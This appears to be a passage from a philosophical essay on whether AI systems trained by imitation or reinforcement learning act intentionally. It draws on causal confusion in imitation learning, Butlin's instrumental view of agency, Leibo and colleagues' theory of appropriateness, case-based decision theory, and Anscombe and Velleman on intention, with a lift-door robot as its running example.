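A copier can also match its demonstrator's acts while responding to the wrong thing. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives an example in which two cars learn to brake from the same recordings. One car's camera shows the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on as soon as the driver brakes. The engineers mask the dashboard for the other car. Both cars learn to predict the driver's braking well. On the road, the car with the masked dashboard drives well, but the other drives badly because it has learned to brake when the brake light is on.

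The light predicts braking well because braking lasts a while. Most of the time that a driver's foot is on the brake, the foot was already there a moment earlier and the light was already on. Version B could go wrong in the same way. In a 100-frame recording where a passenger puts an arm out once and leaves it there, the rule "do whatever the arm was doing in the last frame" is right on 99 frames and wrong only on the one where the passenger decides to hold the door.

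De Haan and colleagues produced the fault on purpose by adding the previous action to the network's input. In the video game Pong, they drew it as a small symbol on the screen. The network with the symbol was better than the one without it at predicting expert moves it had not been trained on, but it scored worse when it played. They also cite earlier results from a realistic driving simulator, comparing a network that received the car's past positions with one that did not.

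| | With past positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting unseen demonstrations (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The collision counts varied a lot between runs, but the overall pattern is clear. The better predictor was the worse driver.

More recordings of the same sort would not reliably fix this, because the light goes with braking in all of them. An intervention can separate the two explanations. If someone switches the light on by hand, the human driver doesn't brake. De Haan and colleagues therefore trained one network that could run with any subset of its inputs hidden, and found which inputs to hide by consulting an expert or by running the resulting policies and comparing their rewards.

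*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) also calls this the latching problem, because the imitator latches on to its own history. In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe it as a persistent hazard of imitation learning, and say that each form of it has so far had a separate fix.

Guo and colleagues wanted a small network to correct a large robot model on site by copying a human operator who takes over when the robot goes wrong. They trained the small network to output the operator's movement minus the movement the large model had been about to make. If the small network receives the large model's intended movement as input, it can cancel that movement out. Guo and colleagues prove that its task then becomes the same as cloning the operator from scratch, which a small network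 with little data does badly. They fixed this by withholding the intended movement from the small network. On a real task of inserting a plug into a socket, two hours of human data then raised the success rate from 10.0% to 53.3%.

Causal confusion matters for intentional action because a network can copy a driver's braking without taking over the driver's reason for it. The driver braked because of a pedestrian, but a network can agree with the driver on nearly every recorded frame while the pedestrian plays no part in its braking. Copying doesn't always lose the demonstrator's reason in this way, since the car with the masked dashboard does respond to the pedestrian. Even then, the pedestrian might only trigger the car's braking, as the approach of someone with boxes triggers version A's rule.

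### Dretske's conditions and an image classifier

The trouble may lie in the kind of learning. The philosopher Patrick Butlin makes the most direct case for this in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022). He argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents and that systems trained on correct answers, which include behavioural cloners, are not. He is concerned with minimal agency, the most basic difference between things that act and things that don't, and leaves planning and reflection aside.

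The argument starts from the American philosopher Fred Dretske, who held that action is behaviour governed by thought. For an output of some type to be an action, Dretske required three things:

- The system has internal states that correlate with some feature of its environment.
- The system learns to produce the output when it is in those states.
- It learns this partly *because* the states correlate with that feature.

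In Butlin's example, a bird pecks at various things and finds that red pellets taste good. Its visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view, and the bird learns to peck when its visual system is in that state. The state's link with red pellets helps explain why the bird now pecks, so for Dretske the bird's "thought" that there are red pellets in front of it governs what it does. A thermostat also has a state that correlates with cold and switches the heating on, but it didn't learn to do this.

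Butlin objects that these conditions are too permissive. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. In training, it assigned each category a probability for a given picture, and an algorithm then adjusted its connections to make the correct label more probable next time. After enough pictures, some pattern of activity inside it correlates with pandas and causes the output "panda", and training strengthened that connection because of the correlation. AlexNet therefore meets all three conditions, yet it doesn't seem to pursue any goal. It has a function, but that isn't enough to make it an agent, since hearts also have a function and aren't agents.

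### Learning from what an output leads to

Butlin blames the kind of feedback AlexNet learned from. It received the right answer for each picture after it responded, and its responses didn't affect which picture came next. A reinforcement learning system instead receives a reward, which may be zero, and enters a new situation that depends partly on what it did. To do well, it has to learn which outputs lead to situations where rewards are available.

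Butlin therefore adds a condition and calls the result the instrumental view. On this view, an agent produces some of its outputs selectively, through a process that includes learning and is sensitive to instrumental value. This means that information about which inputs follow which outputs influences the process, and that the process functions to increase a certain kind of feedback over a whole episode of interaction.

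Q-learning, a standard method, shows what the condition amounts to. The system keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that will follow if it does *a* in situation *s*. After each act it computes the temporal-difference error:

R + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward the system has just received, and Q(s′, a′) is its estimate for the best act in the new situation. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. The system then adjusts Q(s, a) to close part of the gap.

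Suppose engineers train a lift robot in this way. When the doors are closing, it can keep its arm folded, which earns 1 for saving power and lets the lift leave, or extend its arm, which earns nothing but keeps the doors open. If it then chooses to wait, the person gets in, which earns 10 and ends the episode. Let γ be 0.9, let each update close half the gap, and start every estimate at 0. Early on the robot chooses actions at random, and suppose it extends its arm and waits on its first three trips.

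| Trip | Error for extending | New estimate for extending | Error for waiting | New estimate for waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 | 10 − 0 = 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 | 2.25 | 10 − 5 = 5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 0 + 0.9 × 7.5 − 2.25 = 4.5 | 4.5 | 10 − 7.5 = 2.5 | 8.75 |

On the first trip, extending the arm seems worthless. On the second, its estimate rises to 2.25 because it draws on the estimate for waiting, and this is already more than the 1 that keeping the arm folded can earn. With more trips, the estimates settle at 10 for waiting, 9 for extending the arm and 1 for keeping it folded. The robot comes to prefer extending the arm, which never earns a reward itself, because it leads to waiting, which does.

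The update in behavioural cloning has no term for the new situation. It only compares the robot's act with the recorded act.

The condition covers more than Q-learning. Some systems learn a model of their environment and use it to look ahead when choosing an act. Others just average the reward that followed each act in each situation, without representing which situation comes next. Butlin counts both kinds as agents, but generally doesn't count a system that learns which of several slot machines pays best, because pulling a lever doesn't change the situation the system faces next.

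### The mimic

Suppose the lift robot finishes training, and we record what it does in every situation and use behavioural cloning to train a second robot on the recordings. The two robots have the same policy. If instrumental value is what matters, and the arm movement has the same instrumental value in both, why should only the first be an agent?

Butlin discusses this case and holds that the mimic is not an agent. Butlin concedes that, in a sense, the mimic also extends its arm because of what this leads to, since the first robot learned to do it for that reason and the mimic does it because the first robot did. But the mimic's own learning did not depend on what the movement led to, and it would have copied a pointless movement just as readily. For the mimic, Butlin writes, instrumental value is only "an interpretative gloss" on the function that it learned to approximate.

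On Butlin's account, a history of copying would disqualify a system because an output is an action only if it results from the right kind of process, and that process includes the learning. A reward-trained robot remains an agent after its engineers switch the learning off, since its outputs still result from that learning.

The same reasoning applies to version C, the robot that forecasts what will happen and picks the best outcome. If engineers wrote its model of doors and people by hand, it hasn't learned anything, and Butlin says that planning with a model supplied by the programmer is not enough for agency. So this robot would not be an agent, even though it works out that the person needs four seconds and puts its arm out for that reason, while a robot with a reflex learned through rewards would be one. This seems a serious drawback of the view, because version C looked the most like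 a person holding a door.

### Does history matter if the workings are the same?

The standard test for a view like this is the swampman, an exact replica, formed by chance in a swamp, of a living adult. He has no past, so he has never learned anything. Suppose he walks into an office building and sees someone with boxes hurrying towards the lift. His brain does what anyone else's would, and he puts his arm between the doors. If asked why, he says he wanted to let the person in.

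Butlin accepts that the swampman would not be an agent straight away, and thinks this verdict is correct. It is at least consistent. A heart is supposed to pump blood because earlier hearts persisted by pumping it, and this standard makes it possible for a heart to malfunction. A replica heart with no ancestors would pump blood, but it would have no function. Butlin thinks that a system's goals similarly set a standard that its acts can meet or miss, and that this standard comes from the system's history of learning.

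Butlin also sees a problem with judging agency only by what a system does in the present. DQN, which learned to play Atari games by a form of Q-learning, does hardly any more reasoning in the moment than AlexNet. Both turn an image into a set of numbers and pick the highest. If only one of them is an agent, something other than their present reasoning must explain the difference.

This argument is weaker than it looks. DQN's numbers estimate future reward and AlexNet's estimate which label fits, which seems to be a difference between the networks as they are now. Butlin could reply that DQN's numbers are estimates of reward only because of how training shaped them. But suppose engineers train a mimic to reproduce DQN's numbers as well as its moves, and the two networks end up with identical connections. Any test would then give the same result on both. History can still explain how each network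 came to be this way, but it is much harder to see why it should decide whether the next move is intentional, since on Davidson's and Bratman's accounts that depends on what produces the move.

*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) takes the opposite approach and identifies agency with a system's present ability to model what would happen if it acted in different ways. Most of the robots count as agents on one view but not on the other.

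| Robot | Butlin: history of learning from results | *Agency as a functional kind*: present ability to model results |
|---|---|---|
| Version A, written rule | No | No |
| Version B, if it only matches patterns | No | No |
| Version B, if it has come to forecast what its acts would do | No | Yes |
| Version C, with a hand-written model | No | Yes |
| Reward-trained robot with a learned reflex | Yes | No |

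Butlin's later work allows for some of the right-hand column. *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (Butlin, 2023) distinguishes several forms of agency. Reinforcement learning systems meet plausible conditions for the minimal form. Those that search forward through a model of their environment can do something more, which "may reasonably be called action for reasons". *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) argues against making planning the test, and compares systems without a model to the fast, automatic side of human thought.

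The mimic case may show that copying alone doesn't make something a minimal agent in Butlin's sense. But intentional action, as philosophers usually describe it, is closer to acting for reasons than to minimal agency, so the case doesn't show that a copier which has learned to forecast and choose would fail to act intentionally. A network's training history is still good evidence, because training by copying never requires the network to represent results. Without examining its internals, we therefore have less reason to expect that it does.

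### Calling a policy an agent

Training a system with rewards might also not be enough to justify calling it an "agent". The AI alignment researcher Alex Turner objects to the custom in machine learning of using that word for whatever reinforcement learning produces. Training produces a policy, and researchers still have to find out whether the policy plans or pursues any goal that it represents. Turner compares the custom to a detective calling one of the suspects "the criminal". Researchers were already using the word in 1995, long before today's large networks, so they didn't choose it based on evidence about how such networks work.

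The lift example supports Turner. After training, the reward-trained robot could discard its estimates and keep only a list of what to do in each situation. That list might be identical to version A's rule, in which case the arm would come out even when there was a crate in the doorway.

Turner leans towards thinking that reinforcement learning tends to produce goal pursuit, but offers this as a guess about how training turns out in practice. A decent argument for the guess is that predicting the next word gives a network a detailed correction at every step, which leaves little room for anything except good prediction. A reward that arrives only at the end of a long task can be reached in many ways, and representing the goal may be a useful one. Turner also warns against assuming that a network trained only on prediction can't have goals.

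Butlin and Turner disagree partly because they mean different things by agency. Butlin uses "agent" for something with a certain history, and says explicitly that the account does not describe goal-directed behaviour as opposed to habit. Turner uses the idea of agency only for a kind of computation going on now. But anyone who wants to know what a robot will do in front of a crate needs to know about its current computation, and the fact that it learned from rewards is at most a clue to that.

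### How assistants learn

In 2022 Butlin also concluded that base language models such as GPT-3 are not agents. During training, their outputs don't affect what they see next, so they can't learn to exploit such effects. People use them in a way that feeds their outputs back in, but a model can't produce one word for the sake of a later one unless it has learned in conditions where its words affected what it saw next. Butlin noted that developers sometimes added reinforcement learning, as with InstructGPT.

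A typical assistant in 2025 or 2026 starts as a base model. Developers then train it on example conversations, which is behavioural cloning again. Next they apply reinforcement learning, which rewards replies that people or automated systems rate highly, correct answers to maths problems, or programs that pass their tests. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* describes all current cutting-edge language models as reinforcement learners with a penalty for departing from a purely predictive base policy.

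The penalty makes the assistant a blend of copying and reward, and in simple cases one can calculate the mixture. If training maximises the average reward minus β times a standard measure of distance from the base model (the KL divergence), the best policy gives each reply a probability proportional to

π_base(reply) × exp(reward/β)

Suppose the base model gives a rude reply 90% of the time and a polite one 10% of the time, and the rude reply earns a reward of 0 and the polite one a reward of 1. With a heavy penalty (β = 1), the probability of the polite reply rises to about 23%. With a lighter penalty (β = 0.2), it rises to about 94%. A reply that the base model would never give stays at zero probability whatever its reward.

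Butlin's *The agency in language agents* returns to the question of whether such a system is an agent by Butlin's standard. According to *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of course slides from Sorbonne University, Butlin now treats a chatbot without further training as a borderline case, depending on whether the model can learn systematically from its prompt. Butlin does count chatbots trained with reinforcement learning as agents, with a qualification. The training makes them sensitive to how one token sets up later tokens, but it works on single replies and not on whole conversations.

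Whether the same training run produces an agent therefore depends on what one counts as a single output. If each *token* is an output, early tokens change the situation for later ones, and the reward at the end of the reply passes credit back to them, much as it did to the extended arm. If the whole *reply* is one output, the reward follows immediately and nothing comes next. The model is then like the system choosing between slot machines, which Butlin does not count as an agent. In 2022 Butlin treated whole sentences as the outputs of a translation program that compares several sentences before committing to one. Abel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that agency always depends on a frame of reference, and this looks like a clear instance.

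Training on longer tasks largely removes the ambiguity. A model that is learning to fix software runs a command, reads the result, edits a file, runs the tests and gets its reward at the end. What it reads at each step depends on what it did before, so the task can't reasonably be treated as a single output. An assistant trained like this meets the instrumental view's conditions for such tasks about as clearly as DQN does for Atari games. So Butlin's 2022 verdict still applies, or nearly applies, to base models, but not to the assistants most people use.

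A system can learn from its prompt either by example or from results. Guo and colleagues also used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to control a simulated robot. They couldn't retrain it, so they put the operator's corrections into its prompt, and its performance improved. This is still learning by example, because each correction supplies the right movement, as a label would. A system that reads a record of its own failed attempts and works out what to try next is learning from results. According to the slides, Butlin regards Reflexion, a system built to do this, as an unambiguous case of agency.

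Reward training does not turn everything an assistant outputs into an action. Butlin holds that a system becomes an agent gradually, as learning from results comes to explain more of what it does, and that not every output of an agent is an action. An assistant that runs the tests before declaring a bug fixed probably does so because this led to reward in training. The same assistant may open its message with "Great question" because people write that, and reward training may have barely changed the phrase's probability. Developers could check by comparing that probability in the base model and in the assistant, though a change would show only that reward training had an effect, not that the assistant represents a goal. LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* makes the related point that studies finding signs of goals in such models have tended not to establish whether the goals came from the architecture,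 the training or the data.

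## Asking what a person like me does in a situation like this

Whether copying can be intentional depends partly on how people themselves choose what to do. The organisation theorists James March and Johan Olsen argued that people often act without comparing outcomes at all. Managing Research Library's *decision making as rule following*, which summarises a passage from a 1994 book by March, gives three questions that decision makers ask themselves, openly or implicitly:

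- What kind of situation is this?
- What kind of person am I?
- What does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?

Suppose a passenger in a lift sees someone with boxes hurrying towards the closing doors. The passenger is a considerate colleague, and considerate colleagues hold the door for someone who is about to miss the lift. A hospital porter taking a patient to surgery might recognise the same situation and let the doors close, because that is what porters do on an urgent job. Neither has to estimate how long the person with the boxes needs or how much missing the lift would matter.

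March and Olsen (1998), in *The Institutional Dynamics of International Political Orders*, call this way of deciding the logic of appropriateness. They contrast it with the logic of consequences, in which people choose the act whose expected results best fit their preferences. They think any particular political action probably involves both, and they describe four accounts of how the two fit together. In the first, people rely on whichever logic is clearer at the time. In the second, one logic sets the limits of a decision and the other settles the details. In the third, people calculate when a situation is new and come to follow rules as they gain experience of it. The fourth treats one logic as a special case of the other. Either people follow rules to reduce calculation, or calculating is itself what certain people do in certain situations.

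Goldmann (2005), in *Appropriateness and consequences*, objects that the two logics overlap heavily, and that it is hard to tell whether they are theories, perspectives or ideal types. The passenger in the lift, for example, may hold the door both because colleagues do that for each other and so that the other person can get in. So showing that someone did the appropriate thing doesn't show that they had no aim.

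The developmental account adds a complication, because a passenger who once worked out that holding out an arm keeps the doors open, and now does it without thinking, resembles the robot whose engineers stored version C's movements in a table. Most people would still say the passenger holds the door on purpose, though the passenger, unlike the table, could explain what the arm is for.

### A person modelled as a language model

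In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), most of them at Google DeepMind, built a computational theory of human behaviour around the question "What does a person like me do in a situation like this?" They model a person as if the brain contained a large language model trained on the person's culture, and they apply the same idea to machines. AI researchers used to worry about how to specify that a cleaning robot should throw away stray sweet wrappers but not stray phones. A robot built on a language model can instead follow an instruction to behave as a human janitor would.

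Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, describe how such an actor chooses. It keeps a running text called the global workspace, and a typical choice goes like this:

1. An observation, written in words, enters the workspace.
2. The actor retrieves memories that resemble what is in the workspace and adds them.
3. The language model answers questions about the workspace, such as what kind of situation this is, and its answers go into the workspace too.
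4. The language model completes a final prompt, such as "What does Alice do next?", and the actor does whatever the completion says.
5. The whole text becomes a new memory.

Write *o* for the observation and z₁ to z_K for the memories and intermediate thoughts. The act *a* is then a sample from

p(a | φ(o, z₁, …, z_K))

where p is the language model and φ turns the workspace into a prompt. The formula contains no reward and no ranking of outcomes. The actor predicts what Alice would do, and the prediction becomes what Alice does, which is close to the philosopher David Velleman's view of intention.

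In the paper's example, Alice sees an apple and a banana on a table. She remembers that she is hungry and that she likes to eat apples, so the likely completion is that she eats the apple. If she also remembers that her friend Bob told her a few minutes ago to save the apple for him, the likely completion is that she eats the banana. A memory of a rule against eating apples would probably have a stronger effect, and would come up in many other situations involving apples. If the actor first answers a question about Alice's next meal by saying that she has a feast in an hour, Alice may well eat nothing.

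If there is a plate on the table instead of a banana, the actor doesn't need a memory that plates are inedible, because its training already makes eating one very unlikely. Leibo and colleagues explain in the same way why people follow most norms without thinking about them. A sense of how close to stand to someone is in the network's weights (the strengths of its connections), and people can rarely put it into words. A law or a friend's request is at first only in memory, and it affects behaviour only when it is recalled.

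Bob's request mentions the apple but makes the actor less likely to eat it, because of what Bob asked for. If the actor merely favoured words already in its workspace, the request would make it more likely to eat the apple. In Davidson's terms, "Alice likes to eat apples" looks like a pro attitude, the observation supplies the belief, and together they cause the act. An adopted social convention can be a pro attitude too, so on his account someone can act intentionally out of a sense of what people like them do.

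### Weighing consequences as a learned practice

People sometimes list their options, predict what each would lead to and pick the best. In Leibo and colleagues' theory, this is a procedure that people learn from their culture and use where others approve of it, not how minds fundamentally work. In some settings, weighing consequences is what a person like me does. For example, journals reject economists' papers that violate the axioms of expected utility theory, and a manager who decides without a defensible cost-benefit analysis may face professional trouble.

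A goal can enter the process as text. If an actor's workspace contains a statement that the goal is to maximise quarterly profits, the network will produce profitable strategies, because it learned from writing in which people with that goal pursue such strategies. Leibo and colleagues describe this as "parroting" a pattern of goal achievement, and conclude that goal-directed behaviour needs no separate mechanism.

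Asking what a person like me does in a situation like this is more than parroting. Children learn long division by copying a teacher, but once they have learned it, they really are dividing, and their answers depend on the numbers. Likewise, someone may weigh consequences only because their profession expects it. If they then choose what to do based on their forecasts, their behaviour is aimed at a result, regardless of where they got the procedure.

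It can be hard to tell whether the forecasts determine the act. Leibo and colleagues discuss an experiment by Kahan and colleagues in which participants read a table that suggested one conclusion at a glance and the opposite conclusion after calculation. In one version, the table was about a ban on guns. Leibo and colleagues write out how a supporter of gun control might reason. The supporter sees that more cities with a ban had a decrease in crime than an increase, calculates the ratios because that is the proper method, finds that they support the opposite conclusion, and thinks of a reason to disregard them. The reasoning includes the proper procedure, but the supporter's political identity determines the answer. A language model that lists pros and cons before acting could do the same, so the list alone is weak evidence that the model acts to bring about any of the results in it.

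An act can also serve an aim well when the agent understands little about why it works. Leibo and colleagues cite a study of Hadza bow makers, who get most of their meat by hunting. Expert makers did not know some of the trade-offs in bow design, and most participants justified their choices with remarks such as "it is the Hadza way". Yet they plainly make bows on purpose. A maker would cite custom if asked why he shapes the wood as he does, but hunting if asked why he is making a bow. "Because that's what people do" can therefore be a true answer about one step of an action whose overall aim is the agent's own. Version B, the robot trained on recordings, may have no further answer about why it is doing the action as a whole.

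### Precedents with results attached

Leibo and colleagues call an actor convention-sensitive if its choices follow precedent. In a given kind of situation, such an actor becomes more likely to choose a different act as a larger fraction *f* of its memories of what people did there is replaced with memories of that act. The definition does not include how the acts turned out.

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1995), in *Case-Based Decision Theory*, proposed that people compare the present with past cases but also take the results into account. Each remembered case consists of a problem *q*, an act *a* and a result *r*. The chooser gives each act the score

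U(a) = Σ s(now, q) × u(r)

summed over all the remembered cases of that act, and picks the act with the highest score. Here s(now, q) measures how similar the old problem is to the present one, and u(r) measures how good the result was. Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *A Theory of Case-Based Decisions*, offer this as an alternative to expected utility theory for situations in which people can't easily list the possible states of the world or put probabilities on them.

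Suppose the passenger in the lift remembers three earlier occasions.

| What the passenger did | What happened | Similarity to now | Value of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held the door | The doors jammed | 0.9 | −1 |
| Held the door | The person got in | 0.6 | +1 |
| Stepped aside to clear the doorway | The person got in | 0.5 | +1 |

A passenger who copies by similarity alone adds up the similarities, gets 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5 for holding the door and 0.5 for stepping aside, and so holds the door. Gilboa and Schmeidler's formula gives 0.9 × (−1) + 0.6 × 1 = −0.3 for holding the door and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for stepping aside, so the passenger steps aside.

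Copying by similarity alone amounts to treating every precedent as a success, which in the formula means counting every result as +1. This is often reasonable because competent people tend to stop doing things that fail, which helps explain why copying can work for someone who knows nothing about the results.

Which act scores highest depends on where zero is set. If we add 2 to every result, holding the door scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.7 and stepping aside scores 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so holding the door wins. Zero acts as an aspiration level: results above it count in favour of an act, and results below it count against. An act with no remembered cases scores zero. *Case-Based Optimization* points out that a chooser who has found an act that reaches the aspiration level won't experiment with others. The passenger, with a score of 0.5 for stepping aside, will not try the door-open button, even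 if it would work better. Version C could predict what the button does without remembering anyone pressing it.

So case-based choice falls between copying and forecasting. The chooser looks only at the past, but the act depends on what happened and how much the chooser values it. If memory stores the results themselves and the chooser reassesses their value each time, a passenger who stops caring whether others catch the lift will start to choose differently. That looks much more like acting for the sake of a result than copying by similarity alone does.

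The actor that Leibo and colleagues describe could choose in either way. Its memories can include the results of past acts, and a memory of someone's disapproval makes an act less likely, as information about what people accept and not as a numerical reward. But the basic mechanism doesn't guarantee that the network weighs results properly.

A person whose behaviour fits Gilboa and Schmeidler's formula may not be calculating with it. Gilboa, Schmeidler and Wakker (2002) prove that the formula can represent a person's preferences among acts if those preferences meet certain consistency requirements, and they derive both the similarities and the values from the preferences. The theory therefore doesn't explain how people come to have those preferences.

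### Raising the copier or lowering the person

If people mostly choose by completing patterns, and people act intentionally, then choosing this way is compatible with acting intentionally. This defeats the objection that a language model can't act intentionally *because* it only completes patterns. But nerve cells produce both a wave, which is intentional, and a sneeze, which isn't, so sharing a mechanism with people doesn't show which of a system's outputs are intentional.

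People can be sincerely wrong about their reasons, but it doesn't follow that human intention amounts to less than people thought, or that people just complete patterns and invent reasons afterwards. Leibo and colleagues cite split-brain patients, in whom surgeons have cut the main link between the two halves of the brain. When the right half prompts an action, the left half, which handles speech, immediately produces a plausible but made-up reason, which the patient states with full confidence. These cases don't show that people are usually wrong about their reasons. Even on the theory of Leibo and colleagues, if someone asks Alice why she took the banana, "Bob asked me to save the apple" is the right explanation, because without that memory she would probably have eaten the apple.

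The theory must also be true of people if it is to lower our view of human intention. In 2024 Leibo and colleagues said that they did not mean to describe how humans "really are" and that a theory can be judged only by its usefulness. Their 2026 paper cites evidence from neuroscience, including a finding that a language model can predict most of the explainable variation in activity in the brain's language network while people understand language. But that finding is about comprehension, and deciding whether to hold a door could work quite differently.

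They also argue that their theory is simpler because it needs only pattern completion, while rational-choice theories need a mechanism that maximises utility and a utility function for every context. The difference in simplicity is smaller than it sounds, because a network trained on a culture's writing has absorbed a great deal of information about what people want.

Butterfill's distinction between unreflective purposive actions and actions done for reasons suggests a middle position. Everyday politeness may be mostly unreflective, but Alice may choose the banana for a reason after thinking about Bob. If so, the theory would only show that people act on considered reasons less often than they suppose. An AI that copies others could also act purposively without reflection, as people do, provided that its acts occur because they serve some purpose.

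### Where aims and unusual acts come from

Copying seems to require that someone originally wanted something. In their fruit example, Leibo and colleagues assume from the start that Alice is hungry and likes apples. They reply that preferences are themselves completed patterns. When someone thinks "I am the kind of person who likes rock music", they are inferring this from their experiences and the company they keep, rather than reading it off a fixed utility function. This easily explains how the same person could later prefer electronic music. March and Olsen (2005), in *Elaborating the "New Institutionalism"*, similarly hold that institutions teach their members which purposes to pursue as well as how to pursue them.

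The reply works better for music than for hunger, which babies feel before they have learned any culture. Leibo and colleagues concede that their approach explains less about how culture began and how children develop before they acquire it. But an aim doesn't have to originate with the person who has it. A doctor who came to care at medical school about curing patients still wants to cure them. Whether a copier acts intentionally depends on whether it acquires the aim along with the behaviour.

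People also refuse to do what everyone around them does. *Constitution, Choice and Change* (2002) argues that the logic of appropriateness fails as a theory of individual action because it explains action by social structure. March and Olsen had already said in 1998 that it is a logic of individual action, and in 2005 they added that rules compete and need interpreting, so they rarely determine behaviour in detail. Leibo and colleagues deny that people are "culturally programmed dopes". Everyone has several identities, so an official who refuses a bribe that all the other officials take may be doing what an honest person does.

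This defence fits any act. It can explain taking the bribe as what officials do and refusing it as what honest people do. The explanation adds little unless someone can say beforehand which identity the official will act on. The computational version has an advantage here, because researchers can edit a simulated official's memories and check whether the choice changes as the theory predicts, which they can't do with a real official.

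### Descartes's test

The psychologist B. F. Skinner explained speech as a set of responses to stimuli. In 1959, the linguist Noam Chomsky similarly objected that Skinner could identify the stimulus only after hearing the response. *Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled* (2026) builds on this objection to argue that human speech is appropriate to situations without being caused by them, and that this is not true of language models.

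The argument goes back to Descartes, who in 1637 asked how to tell a person from a machine in human form. He thought a machine might utter words when something acted on its organs, but could not vary them to reply fittingly to whatever someone said, as even the least intelligent people can. Language models now do this, so the 2026 paper distinguishes productivity from creativity. Productivity is the ability to form new structures out of given elements, and the paper grants that language models have plenty of it, mentioning OpenAI's disproof of a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Creativity is using that ability in ways that suit the situation but that no identifiable stimulus determines. A passenger in a lift, for example, may mention the weather, complain about the doors or stay silent, whereas a language model produces an output whenever it receives an input, and only then.

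The paper extends the argument to AI agents, which serve goals people gave them even when they act long after receiving an instruction. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents launched in January 2026, agents wrote more than 120,000 posts within days and discussed a religion of their own. But people had registered the agents and directed them to post, and a timer regularly prompted them to take part. According to the paper, adding randomness would not help, because being random doesn't make behaviour appropriate.

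This comparison between people and models is uneven because Chomsky's complaint was about *what* people say, while the paper's point about models is mostly about *when* they produce something. Anyone who knows that a prompt has arrived can predict that the model will reply, but not that the reply will disprove a conjecture. People also tend to answer when asked a question.

Memory may also explain much of the apparent freedom. Someone who sees only Alice and the fruit can't tell why she takes the banana, because the cause is Bob's earlier request. The paper answers that pointing to complicated internal states doesn't explain how people's speech comes to suit their situation. But Leibo and colleagues do offer an explanation, which is that a network that has learned from many fitting remarks produces another one. This may be false of people, but it is the kind of explanation the paper says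 is missing, and the paper allows that science may yet explain ordinary speech.

The paper also holds that a model's outputs are appropriate only by standards that people apply to them, so the model merely functions or malfunctions. If Leibo and colleagues are right, much the same is true of people's behaviour, since a shared pattern of approval and disapproval makes it appropriate.

Even if the argument succeeded, it would show more about freedom than about intention. The passenger puts out an arm because someone with boxes is running towards the lift. That is a response to an obvious stimulus, but the passenger still holds the door on purpose. A waiter who brings coffee only when a customer orders it also brings it intentionally every time.

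## Predicting an act and deciding on it

"I am going to be sick" and "I am going to take a walk" have the same grammar, but the first is normally a prediction and the second normally expresses an intention. This difference matters for any system that acts by predicting what it will do next, such as Leibo and colleagues' simulated Alice. The output "Alice eats the banana" might be only a prediction, like "I am going to be sick", rather than a decision.

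Near the start of *Intention*, Anscombe distinguishes predicting an act from expressing an intention to do it. *A guide to Anscombe’s Intention, §§1-31* explains that grammar can't separate the two, because the same sentence can express either. "I am going to fail this exam" is a prediction when said by a student who hasn't studied, but it expresses an intention when said by one who means to fail in order to leave the school. Anscombe found the difference in how the speaker would justify the remark. The unprepared student would cite evidence, such as unread textbooks, while the other would give a reason *for failing*. The same person can also make both kinds of statement about one act. Someone giving up smoking may say "I'm not going to smoke tonight" and mean it, while believing that they probably will.

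Predictions and intentions also go wrong in different ways. Anscombe imagines a man shopping from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If both lists say butter but the basket contains margarine, the detective should correct his record, while the man should go back for butter. It would be absurd for the man to change his list instead. His mistake, as Anscombe puts it, is one of performance and not of judgment.

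During training, a base language model is in the detective's position, because training corrects its predictions to match the text. When the model writes for a user, there is no independent text that its next word could fail to match.

### Beliefs that make themselves true

Some philosophers nevertheless think that an intention is a special kind of prediction. In 1989 Velleman defined an intention as an expectation that makes itself true, that the agent has because of a wish for it to come true, and that represents itself as an expectation of this kind. On this definition, a passenger intends to hold a lift door if they expect to hold it, the expectation leads them to hold it, they have the expectation because they want it to come true, and they represent it as working in this way.

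Velleman (2004), in *Replies to Discussion on The Possibility of Practical Reason*, explains that expecting to do something can lead people to do it because they want to know what they are doing. They could satisfy this wish by watching themselves, but it is easier to wait until they know what they are about to do and then do that. The passenger may want to be kind and also want to get upstairs quickly. Once they think "I'm going to hold the door", holding it makes sense to them and standing still would be puzzling, so their wish to know what they are doing strengthens the motive to be kind.

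Velleman thinks that knowing what you are doing includes understanding why you are doing it, and that a reason for an act is a consideration that would make the act make sense to you. Not needing new shoes is a reason against buying them because it makes the purchase harder to understand. He thinks this also covers reasons that mention no further result, such as "I'm punctual" or "I'm his friend". These are good answers to March and Olsen's question about what a person like me does in a situation like this, so Velleman's agent has something in common with an imitator.

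The definition includes the wish because of cases like the insomniac in Holton's *Velleman on Intention* (2009). He believes he won't fall asleep, the belief keeps him awake, and he realises that it does. His belief makes itself true, but he doesn't intend to stay awake. If he believed it because he *wanted* to stay awake, it would be much more plausible that he intended to.

### Testing a language model against the definition

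Suppose a language model controls the lift robot. It reads a description of the scene and gives the command "extend arm" a probability of 0.9. A sampling program then draws a command according to the model's probabilities.

The definition first requires an expectation about one's own act. A base model learned to predict text by other people, so the 0.9 it assigns is an estimate of how likely a writer is to continue that way. An assistant's training includes many of its own outputs, and in use, it normally writes the text in the assistant's turns. Its predictions there are at least about what it will do, whether or not it represents them as predictions about itself.

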